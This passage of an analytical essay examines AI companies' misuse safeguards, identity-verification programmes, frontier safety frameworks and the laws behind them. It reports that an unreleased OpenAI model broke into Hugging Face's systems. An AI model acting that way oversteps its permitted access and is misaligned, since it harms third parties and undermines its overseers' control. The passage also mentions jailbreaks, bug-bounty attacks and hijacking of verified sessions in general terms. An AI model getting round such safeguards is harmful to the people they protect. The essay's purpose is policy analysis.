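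In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power and water. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of the project's partners could affect more than 100 million people, and expects many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. The expansion is an attempt to create what the UK AI Security Institute calls an adaptation buffer.

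Of the changes in the sequence, this one would do most to hinder a very large attack. It keeps the model away from most attackers, and once a flaw is repaired, neither thieves nor saboteurs can exploit it, whichever AI system they use. But repairing flaws takes longer than finding them. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, which remain open to attack until they are patched, and Anthropic described checking, reporting and patching them as the bottleneck.

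Minor misuse does not seem to have prompted the restriction. Anthropic's stated reason was what the model could do in the company's own tests, not the extortion or espionage campaigns. Those campaigns may have made the danger easier to believe, but Anthropic could see it without them. Mythos therefore supports the inoculation argument less than the timing might suggest.

The restriction also counts against the spending version of the critics' claim, because Anthropic held back a product it could have sold widely. However, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, which is good publicity for a company that sells AI.

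The limits on access soon failed in at least one case. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that a small group of outsiders had been using Mythos Preview since its release. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used leaked information about the company's habits to guess where to find the model. They reportedly did not use it for attacks. Anthropic's September report describes a Russian-speaking criminal who attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, partly in search of an unreleased Claude model, but never reached one.

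Anthropic wanted to release a model of this strength eventually, but planned to try new safeguards first on a weaker Opus model, where a failure would do less damage. On 2 June it wrote that it didn't have safeguards good enough for a general release and knew of no other developer that did. A week later it released Claude Fable 5, which made Mythos-level abilities widely available but blocked much security work. SecurityWeek explains that sensitive hacking and biology requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

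On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company had to disable both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order seemed to rest on a narrow jailbreak that amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. The company objected that other public models could do this and that defenders did it every day. The government lifted the ban after Anthropic added more safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

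No filter can fully solve the problem at the center of the dispute, because defenders and attackers often need the same answer. In August, Anthropic began offering more customers the results of Mythos's work without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes tools that give a customer a patch or a security alert but no way to ask for an attack. The restriction should obstruct a saboteur as much as a thief, because neither can direct the model.

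### OpenAI checks who is asking

OpenAI relied more on checking who its users were. It launched its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026, and in April *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that it would grow to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Applicants verify their identity, and those who pass the strictest checks can use GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses less security work than the ordinary model.

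OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the levels of access with a flaw that was already public. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write code to exploit the flaw. For a verified defender, GPT-5.5 wrote the code but would not try it on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, offered to a smaller group, built a tool for attacking the live site and tested it on a practice server.

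OpenAI wrote in April that it was neither practical nor appropriate to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's approach. By October the two companies' approaches were much closer. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, an individual can apply for the lowest of three tiers with a photo ID, and the company aims to answer in two days. The highest tier is for teams that test systems such as power grids. It allows each organisation up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews applications together with the US government. Every tier forbids both extortion and physical damage, so the same rules cover petty crime and sabotage.

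OpenAI's stated reason for expanding its programme was the coming of stronger models, not a scandal. The checks would hinder a lone attacker who fears being traced, whether they plan a theft or a blackout, but would do less against a state that can set up a real security firm. The checks also work only if the company can see what its users do, so OpenAI may limit access for customers whose data it does not retain, and Anthropic requires most members of its programme to let it keep their data.

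### Which defences carry over

These cases suggest which defences might also help against a biological weapon. The table shows whether each defence is likely to help and why.

| Defence | Carries over to a weapons project? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators | Probably | Linking accounts, resellers and payments takes the same skills whatever the accounts are for. |
| Account monitoring | Partly | Rotating accounts and dodging bans look alike across crimes, but a weapons project may involve few accounts and little traffic. |
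| Identity checks | Partly | They deter people who fear being traced, but not a state laboratory with genuine staff. |
| Filter software | Yes, but its rules do not | The same program can screen for any subject once someone has written rules and examples for it. |
| Bug bounties | Yes, if the company blocks the technique | Many jailbreaks work on several subjects at once. |
| Specialist knowledge of biology | No | Hacking and fraud cases never require anyone to learn it. |
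| Detection that learns from many similar attempts | No | There are too few weapons projects to learn from. |

There is fairly good evidence that the same investigators work on both everyday and catastrophic misuse. One team at Anthropic investigated all seven kinds of misuse in the company's September report, including scams, hacking and biology, and resellers turned up in both the scam and biology cases.

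Anthropic now runs an identity verification programme for the life sciences alongside the one for hacking, according to Liu's *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*. In both fields, criminals can get around the checks by taking over a session that someone else has verified. One criminal in Anthropic's September report sent people to fake verification sites that passed their details to the real ones, then took over their sessions after they had completed genuine identity checks.

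The dates suggest that Anthropic's filters and bug bounties also spread from biology to hacking, the opposite of the direction the inoculation argument implies. By the end of May 2025, before it identified the extortion campaign, the company had switched on its biology filters and was already paying for reports of universal jailbreaks. It began building the classifier for that type of hacking later. In 2026 Anthropic opened a programme for reporting hacking jailbreaks in Fable 5, after a public bug bounty that, according to SC Media, drew about 100,000 attempts and produced no universal jailbreak. The methods may well carry over in both directions, but so far there is better evidence that work on catastrophic misuse helped with hacking than the reverse.

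Knowledge of biology is the hardest thing to carry over from work on hacking, because there is little of it there. Understanding break-ins helps an investigator spot a stolen password, but not judge from a grant application whether a change to a virus would make it spread more easily. Someone also has to decide which research to block. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic widened its filters to cover much more dual-use research as its models improved. The company could not have learned from hacking cases which research to include.

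### A thousand frauds and one weapon

An example with invented numbers shows why repetition matters. Suppose a company has 10 million users, of whom 1,000 attempt fraud each month. Its detector flags 90% of those 1,000 and wrongly flags one honest user in 10,000. Investigators receive about 1,900 alerts a month, and nearly half are for real fraud attempts.

The detector misses 100 frauds a month. Suppose banks and victims report 20 of them. The company can look for what those 20 have in common and adjust the detector. If the detector then catches 95% of frauds instead of 90%, reports of missed frauds should fall from about 20 a month to about 10. The company would know within a few months whether the change had worked.

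Now suppose that one of the 10 million users is planning a biological weapon, and that a second detector has the same error rates.

| | Fraud | Weapons project |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier examples | 1,000 a month | None |
| Real cases among the alerts | 900 of about 1,900 | At most 1 of about 1,000 |
| Missed cases that somebody reports | 20 a month | None before an attack |
| Time needed to tell whether a change helped | A few months | Longer than anyone can wait |

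The weapons detector still has a 90% chance of flagging the project, but investigators must pick it out from about 1,000 innocent users. The 90% is also a guess, because the company has no earlier projects to measure it on, and if the detector misses one, the company may first hear of it from a hospital.

Hacking falls between these two cases. Anthropic's 832 banned accounts average roughly 70 a month, far fewer than the 1,000 frauds in the example but enough for investigators to find patterns.

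A company can make up for some of the missing experience. It can pay specialists to stage 1,000 weapons projects and measure how many the detector catches, or have a language model write examples, as Anthropic did for its biology filters. The detector will then be good at catching projects like the staged ones, but a real project may not resemble them.

Longer projects are also easier to detect. If each conversation has a 1% chance of raising an alarm, someone who needs 200 conversations has an 87% chance of raising at least one, compared with 10% for someone who needs only ten. These figures hold only if each conversation's chance is independent of the others, and a good disguise may work every time, as the spies' cover story did for a while.

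### When a focus on visible abuse matters

Safeguards built in response to visible abuse can also protect against catastrophe if they target steps that both require. Everyday and catastrophic hacking often share such steps. An extortion gang and a saboteur both have to break in, so a company embarrassed by the gang could build a safeguard that also stops the saboteur. Tracing linked accounts or repairing flawed software would help against both, but blocking ransom notes would help only against the gang.

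Biology mostly doesn't meet the first condition. No petty crime requires someone to make a virus spread more easily, so a company that polices everyday abuse gets little practice at recognising such work. It may still gain better investigators and account monitoring, but not the knowledge to judge what they find. A company that worked only on visible abuse would be much less prepared for a biological weapon than its record on scams or deepfakes might suggest.

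Even in hacking, lessons from attacks with older models may not apply to attacks with newer ones. The cover story that Anthropic saw in June 2025 worked again by September, and Mythos then brought a large jump in ability within months. Anthropic found no hacking misuse of its Fable or Mythos models up to August 2026. This is good news about their safeguards, but it also means the company had no small incidents involving those models to learn from.

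When small incidents don't happen or come too late to learn from, a company has to test its safeguards itself, by paying people to attack them and by trying new safeguards on weaker models first. A company that acted only after bad press would not do either.

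## Frontier safety commitments and the laws behind them

A company can promise in advance to do this kind of testing. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and xAI, made promises about severe risks, and four more signed later. Several governments have since made parts of those promises compulsory. The promises concern catastrophic misuse much more than scams or deepfakes, so they should counteract the bias that critics allege. Their effect depends on how easily a company can rewrite them and what it loses by breaking them.

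### What the companies promised

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the commitments. Each company agreed to assess its most capable models for severe risks before release, to decide in advance how much risk would be intolerable, and to explain which safeguards would keep the risk below that level. If no safeguards could do so, it agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each also agreed to publish a policy covering all this, called a frontier safety framework, before the next summit in France.

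The promises are voluntary. Each company sets its own thresholds and may change its approach later if it publicly explains why. The promise most relevant to everyday abuse is to help users recognise AI-generated pictures and sound. That could expose a fake video of a politician, but it does little for a woman whose classmates already know that the nude picture of her is fake.

Twelve companies have published safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six signatories that had not published one, including Mistral AI in France and Zhipu AI in China. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two other Chinese developers, had neither signed the commitments nor published a framework.

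METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the 12 frameworks as they stood in December 2025. METR is a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Counting the threats in its comparison gives this picture:

| Threat | Frameworks that list it |
|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | 11 of 12 |
| Hacking or malware | 11 |
| Loss of control, or AI that automates AI research | 8 |
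| Manipulation | 2 |
| Illegal discrimination | 2 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 1 |
| Scams | 0 |
| Sexual deepfakes of adults | 0 |

Cohere, which sells mainly to businesses, is the only company that leaves biological weapons off its list and the only one that includes child sexual exploitation. It wrote in its framework that research on some of the more extreme risks, such as AI that copies itself, was too immature to rely on. Its choices fit the earlier point that business customers pay for protection from embarrassment.

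Most frameworks, like OpenAI's and Anthropic's, require extra safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability. OpenAI has a "Critical" level above its "High" one, at which a model needs safeguards during development as well as before release. METR found that nine of the 12 frameworks set conditions for halting a release and eight set conditions for halting development.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) limits the framework to risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Scams are plausible and measurable, but they long predate AI, and each one does limited damage. When OpenAI adopted these criteria in April 2025, it also moved persuasion out of the framework, choosing to handle it through rules on model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

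A company may therefore work hard on a threat that its framework leaves out. Anthropic, for example, points to its usage policy for harms outside its framework. But a framework can require a company to delay a product until a safeguard is ready, whereas a usage policy mostly restricts customers. xAI had signed the Seoul commitments, but nothing in them clearly required it to hold back a tool for undressing people in photographs.

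### What the frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, a group that rates how AI companies manage risk. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). The criteria fell into four equally weighted areas: finding risks, analysing them, treating them with safeguards, and governance.

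| Company | Overall score | Score for safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 41% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 38% |
| G42 | 24% | 24% |
| Meta | 21% | 20% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 27% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 28% |
| Amazon | 18% | 23% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 8% |
| Naver | 10% | 8% |
| Cohere | 8% | 12% |

These scores look very low partly because the standard comes from industries with decades of practice. A fairer comparison is with what AI companies have already promised. A company that copied the best existing wording on every criterion would score 51%, nearly three times the median of 18%.

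Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, so outsiders often can't tell whether a company has broken its own rules. None promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Several measured their risks against those of competitors, which would allow standards to fall across the industry without any company breaking its commitments.

SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third, which is a reason for some caution about that score. Stelling and colleagues also scored only what companies wrote, which can differ greatly from what they do. xAI, for example, had committed to sharing test results, but released Grok 4 without a model card and published one only later. A draft of its framework set specific limits on dangerous abilities. The final version, from August 2025, dropped them, and Grok 4 already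 exceeded the draft's limits for hacking.

Still, the scores may reflect what companies do in practice. When FAR.AI attacked four companies' models in July 2026, Claude and GPT resisted the attacks, Gemini did worse and Grok did worst. SaferAI's scores rank the four companies in the same order. Two unrelated rankings would agree this well about one time in 12, so the match is suggestive at most. If the link is real, the promises may have led to the safeguards, or the companies that care most about safety may both make stronger promises and build stronger safeguards.

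### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's April 2025 revision added a provision under which the company "may adjust" its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the other developer's.

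The condition about overall risk is weaker than it sounds, because a second chatbot that explains how to make a weapon may add little risk if a careless rival's chatbot already does so. The last condition does set a minimum, but how low it is depends on the careless rival.

Such a clause can discourage companies from dropping their safeguards. In the earlier example of two companies with filters costing 5% of their computing bills, each saved money by dropping its filter if the other kept its own. But if each knows that the other would follow, dropping the filter raises its yearly cost from $0.5 billion to $0.8 billion, so both have a reason to keep their filters. This deters only a rival that takes the risk seriously. If a rival doesn't and drops its safeguards anyway, the clause lets a second company weaken its own, which leaves two models with weaker safeguards instead of one.

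Anthropic made a bigger change. Its original policy was to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. On 24 February 2026, it replaced this commitment with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

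Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change:

- Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick biology tests, which ruled out a strong argument that the risk was low but did not prove that it was high.
- Governments had become less interested in regulating AI safety, so Anthropic could not count on them to make rivals take the same precautions.
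- One company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. A RAND report judged that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

Anthropic also argued that if careful companies paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, though it conceded that this had not yet happened. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

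The new policy still contains some promises to delay, but these depend on what competitors do. They apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as models that can compress two years of AI progress into one.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly leads, and no rival will soon have such a model | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
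| Every rival with such a model, or close to one, has strong safeguards | To delay until its own are at least as good |
| A rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a serious effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| The race is close and at least one rival is careless | No promise to delay |

The last row is an inference from the other three. It describes the situation in which commercial pressure would be greatest, which may also be the most likely situation. Amodei wrote in November that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

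On misuse, though, Anthropic gave up less than the headlines suggested. Its new policy still commits it to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals do, and to extend them to novel weapons when its models become capable enough. Anthropic had earlier worried that companies would drop their filters to save money, and this commitment addresses that worry.

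People disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many who follow the company closely think it did, and that some now consider safety commitments from AI companies worthless. Khlaaf, quoted by the AI Now Institute, called the change "a strategic announcement to show that they're open for business". *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, replies that the company had always reserved the right to revise its key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

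The reply is accurate, but it is a large concession. If a company can rewrite a promise whenever it likes, only the risk to its reputation discourages it from doing so. Anthropic rewrote its promise despite the bad press.

The original promise still had some use. Anthropic says the policy led it to build its biology classifiers, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the first version. This is the company's assessment of its own policy, but the dates are consistent with it. Anthropic activated ASL-3 because its rules required protection when it could not rule out a danger, and a company without such rules could more easily have waited for proof of the danger.

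### xAI's framework after the Grok scandal

xAI (2026) put a new framework into effect on 30 June. It covers CBRN weapons, hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Sexual deepfakes are not among its four main risk areas, although the framework took effect less than six months after Grok filled X with them. A company that let scandals set its priorities would probably have written a different list.

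xAI attributes its list of risks to the code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act. METR's comparison from six months earlier did not show manipulation as a category in xAI's framework.

xAI makes one firm promise, to release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Much of the rest is optional. If people are using Grok in an attack, xAI "may take steps" to cut off their accounts. If leaving a system running would make a disaster more likely, it "may temporarily fully shut down" that system. The sections on weapons and hacking set no score that a model must reach before release.

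FAR.AI's tests came in July, within weeks of the new framework. xAI had written that it trained Grok to resist jailbreaks and secured it with filters and monitoring. Those statements could all be true even if the model's hacking safeguards cost an estimated $24 to break. Outsiders have little basis for contradicting a company when its framework lets it decide what is acceptable.

### Two companies slow down

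OpenAI had to apply its strictest rules in August 2026, when it concluded that an unreleased model, Astra, might have Critical hacking abilities. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused one type of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that type on hold. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold and that it needed stronger safeguards.

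OpenAI also began monitoring its models more closely. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead at about 20%, close to that of Anthropic's first biology filter. OpenAI said the changes were not just a reaction to the breach. That may be true, but the breach and the threshold came within the same few weeks, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the framework contributed.

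At the same time, OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were reaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. Changing rules just as they start to apply is awkward, even if the old ones were out of date. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for this work. OpenAI disputes that and says the team remains.

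Anthropic announced its own slowdown on 30 November. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January at the earliest. It wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment, or how reliably it behaves as intended. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

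Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports a separate decision that matters more for misuse. Amodei said Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. If the shortfall version of the critics' claim were right, companies would release models with known gaps in their protection. In this case, Anthropic found a gap and held its models back, at least for a time.

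No binding promise seems to have required either decision. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its general pledge to pause, and in April it clarified only that it was still free to do so (Anthropic, 2026). Amodei described the training delay as a standard the company had recently set for itself.

### What the delay cost

Investors did not punish Anthropic for delaying its next AI model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened that morning, a gain of at least $70 billion for a company worth more than $1 trillion.

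The rise is weak evidence that markets reward caution. It is a single opening price, and the same essay contained proposals for new laws and news that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional staff to safety and security work. Rumours had also spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way for AI to defeat encryption. Anthropic did not confirm them, but some buyers may have been betting on the company's technical lead. The price is still evidence against the idea that investors automatically sell when a company slows down for safety.

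Investors may also have thought the delay would set Anthropic back very little. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose model suggests that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company will have six more weeks of ideas to use when pretraining starts.

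The group expects more from another of Amodei's announcements. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research into stronger ones. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept doing this as AI took over more of the research, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later. The 60 to 90 day wait that Amodei wants the law to require would delay it by about two months.

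One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was "safety-washing". Outsiders can't rule out that Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and was about to spend the time and computing power on later stages of training anyway. The staff transfers and the pause on releases are more credible because both take something away from the products Anthropic sells.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) describes how responsible practices can help a company recruit. He asks people who join Anthropic because of such a practice to say so to the companies they turned down, and writes that those companies then become "much more interested" in the practice. This reputational incentive comes from skilled recruits instead of the public, and recruits may care about a catastrophe that has not happened. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*,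 likes the idea but worries that candidates might name whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about.

Anthropic was also under pressure from critics of its record on catastrophic risk. Nolan reports that more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and that a coalition had declared days earlier that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Bad publicity may therefore have influenced the delay, even though there was no scandal over misuse.

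### What the laws punish

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act's rules for the most capable models now make safety frameworks a legal duty. These laws are about very large harms. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. All the AI-related scams reported to the FBI in 2025 cost $893 million, which would be below the $1 billion threshold even if one incident had caused them all.

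The table compares these laws with two that deal with visible abuse. The New York figures are the ones the governor announced when signing the act in December 2025. The legislature had first passed fines ten times as high.

| Law | Maximum penalty | What it punishes |
|---|---|---|
| UK Online Safety Act (visible abuse) | 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is higher | A service's failure to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content |
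| US Take It Down Act (visible abuse) | Two years in prison for posting an image of an adult, three for a child; about $53,000 per violation for a platform | Posting intimate images without consent; a platform's failure to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request |
| EU AI Act, most capable models (frontier risk) | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Failure to assess and reduce severe risks, among other duties |
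| California's SB 53 (frontier risk) | $1 million per violation | Failure to publish a framework, follow it or report serious incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act (frontier risk), from January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Much the same as in California |

The Take It Down Act's prison terms are the only penalties that punish harm already done, and they apply to the person who posts the image. The other penalties apply to companies that fail to prepare or respond, so a regulator can impose them before a catastrophe happens.

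The laws differ more in who sets the standard. Parliament and Ofcom decide what the Online Safety Act requires, and the EU sets duties that companies cannot write for themselves. California requires a company to follow the framework it wrote, so a vague framework is harder to violate. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

Punishing broken promises also gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic and OpenAI now each publish a document for legal purposes alongside their main safety policy. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's main policy because it was more comprehensive than the legal document. If regulators enforce only the legal documents, the most ambitious promises will remain voluntary.

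European law has nevertheless expanded the risks that companies cover. OpenAI had moved persuasion out of its own framework in 2025, but the document it wrote to meet the Californian and European rules includes harmful manipulation. xAI added the same category.

### Whether the fines are large enough

The $100 billion company in the earlier worked example turned down the catastrophe safeguard because buying it would have left the company $50 million a year worse off. When abuse was profitable, it turned down the scandal safeguard because of the same $50 million shortfall. Suppose the company has revenue of $10 billion a year, and a regulator would fine it only if it lacked the safeguard. The company would then buy the safeguard if the fines would otherwise average more than $50 million a year.

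| Law | Largest fine | What would outweigh $50 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| UK Online Safety Act | $1 billion | A 5% yearly chance of the largest fine |
| EU AI Act, most capable models | $300 million | A 17% yearly chance of the largest fine |
| New York's RAISE Act | $3 million | About 17 fines every year |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million | 50 fines every year |

In purely financial terms, the American state laws barely affect the decision, while the British law could determine it. Under the AI Act, fines for banned practices, which now include making non-consensual intimate images, can reach 7% of turnover, more than twice the ceiling for failing to control catastrophic risks. The largest fines are therefore for visible abuse, although the companies' promises focus more on catastrophic risks.

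The chance of a fine matters as much as its size. Ofcom has spent almost eleven months investigating X without accusing it of a violation, so a company might reasonably estimate its yearly risk of the maximum fine at well below 5%. The European Commission could not fine developers of the most capable models until August 2026.

Losing the right to sell a model would cost a company more than most of these fines. The company in the example takes in about $27 million a day, so it would lose more from two days off the market than from 50 Californian fines. The EU can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and the US government's June order forced Anthropic to disable two of its models for everyone. Such powers could make safeguards against catastrophe worth paying for even where the fines do not, if companies expect governments to use those powers when a safeguard is missing.

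SB 53 may influence companies more through publicity than through fines. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If a company has committed in its framework to running a biology filter, it can't lawfully drop the filter without disclosure to save on computing costs. This partly addresses Amodei's fear that companies will quietly stop paying for their filters, though a company could still drop its filter if it were willing to publish its reasons.

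Amodei wants federal law to go further and require testing by outsiders. In Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, he argues that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to demand more. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they have followed the rules. Mowshowitz agrees, and adds that liability isn't enough on its own because "the incentives do not line up".

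The existing laws also don't cover some of the companies that most need them. In the worked example, a catastrophe safeguard paid for itself at any company worth more than $200 billion, so outside pressure matters most for smaller ones. But SB 53 requires a framework only from developers with revenue above $500 million a year, so a small company with a powerful model doesn't have to publish one.
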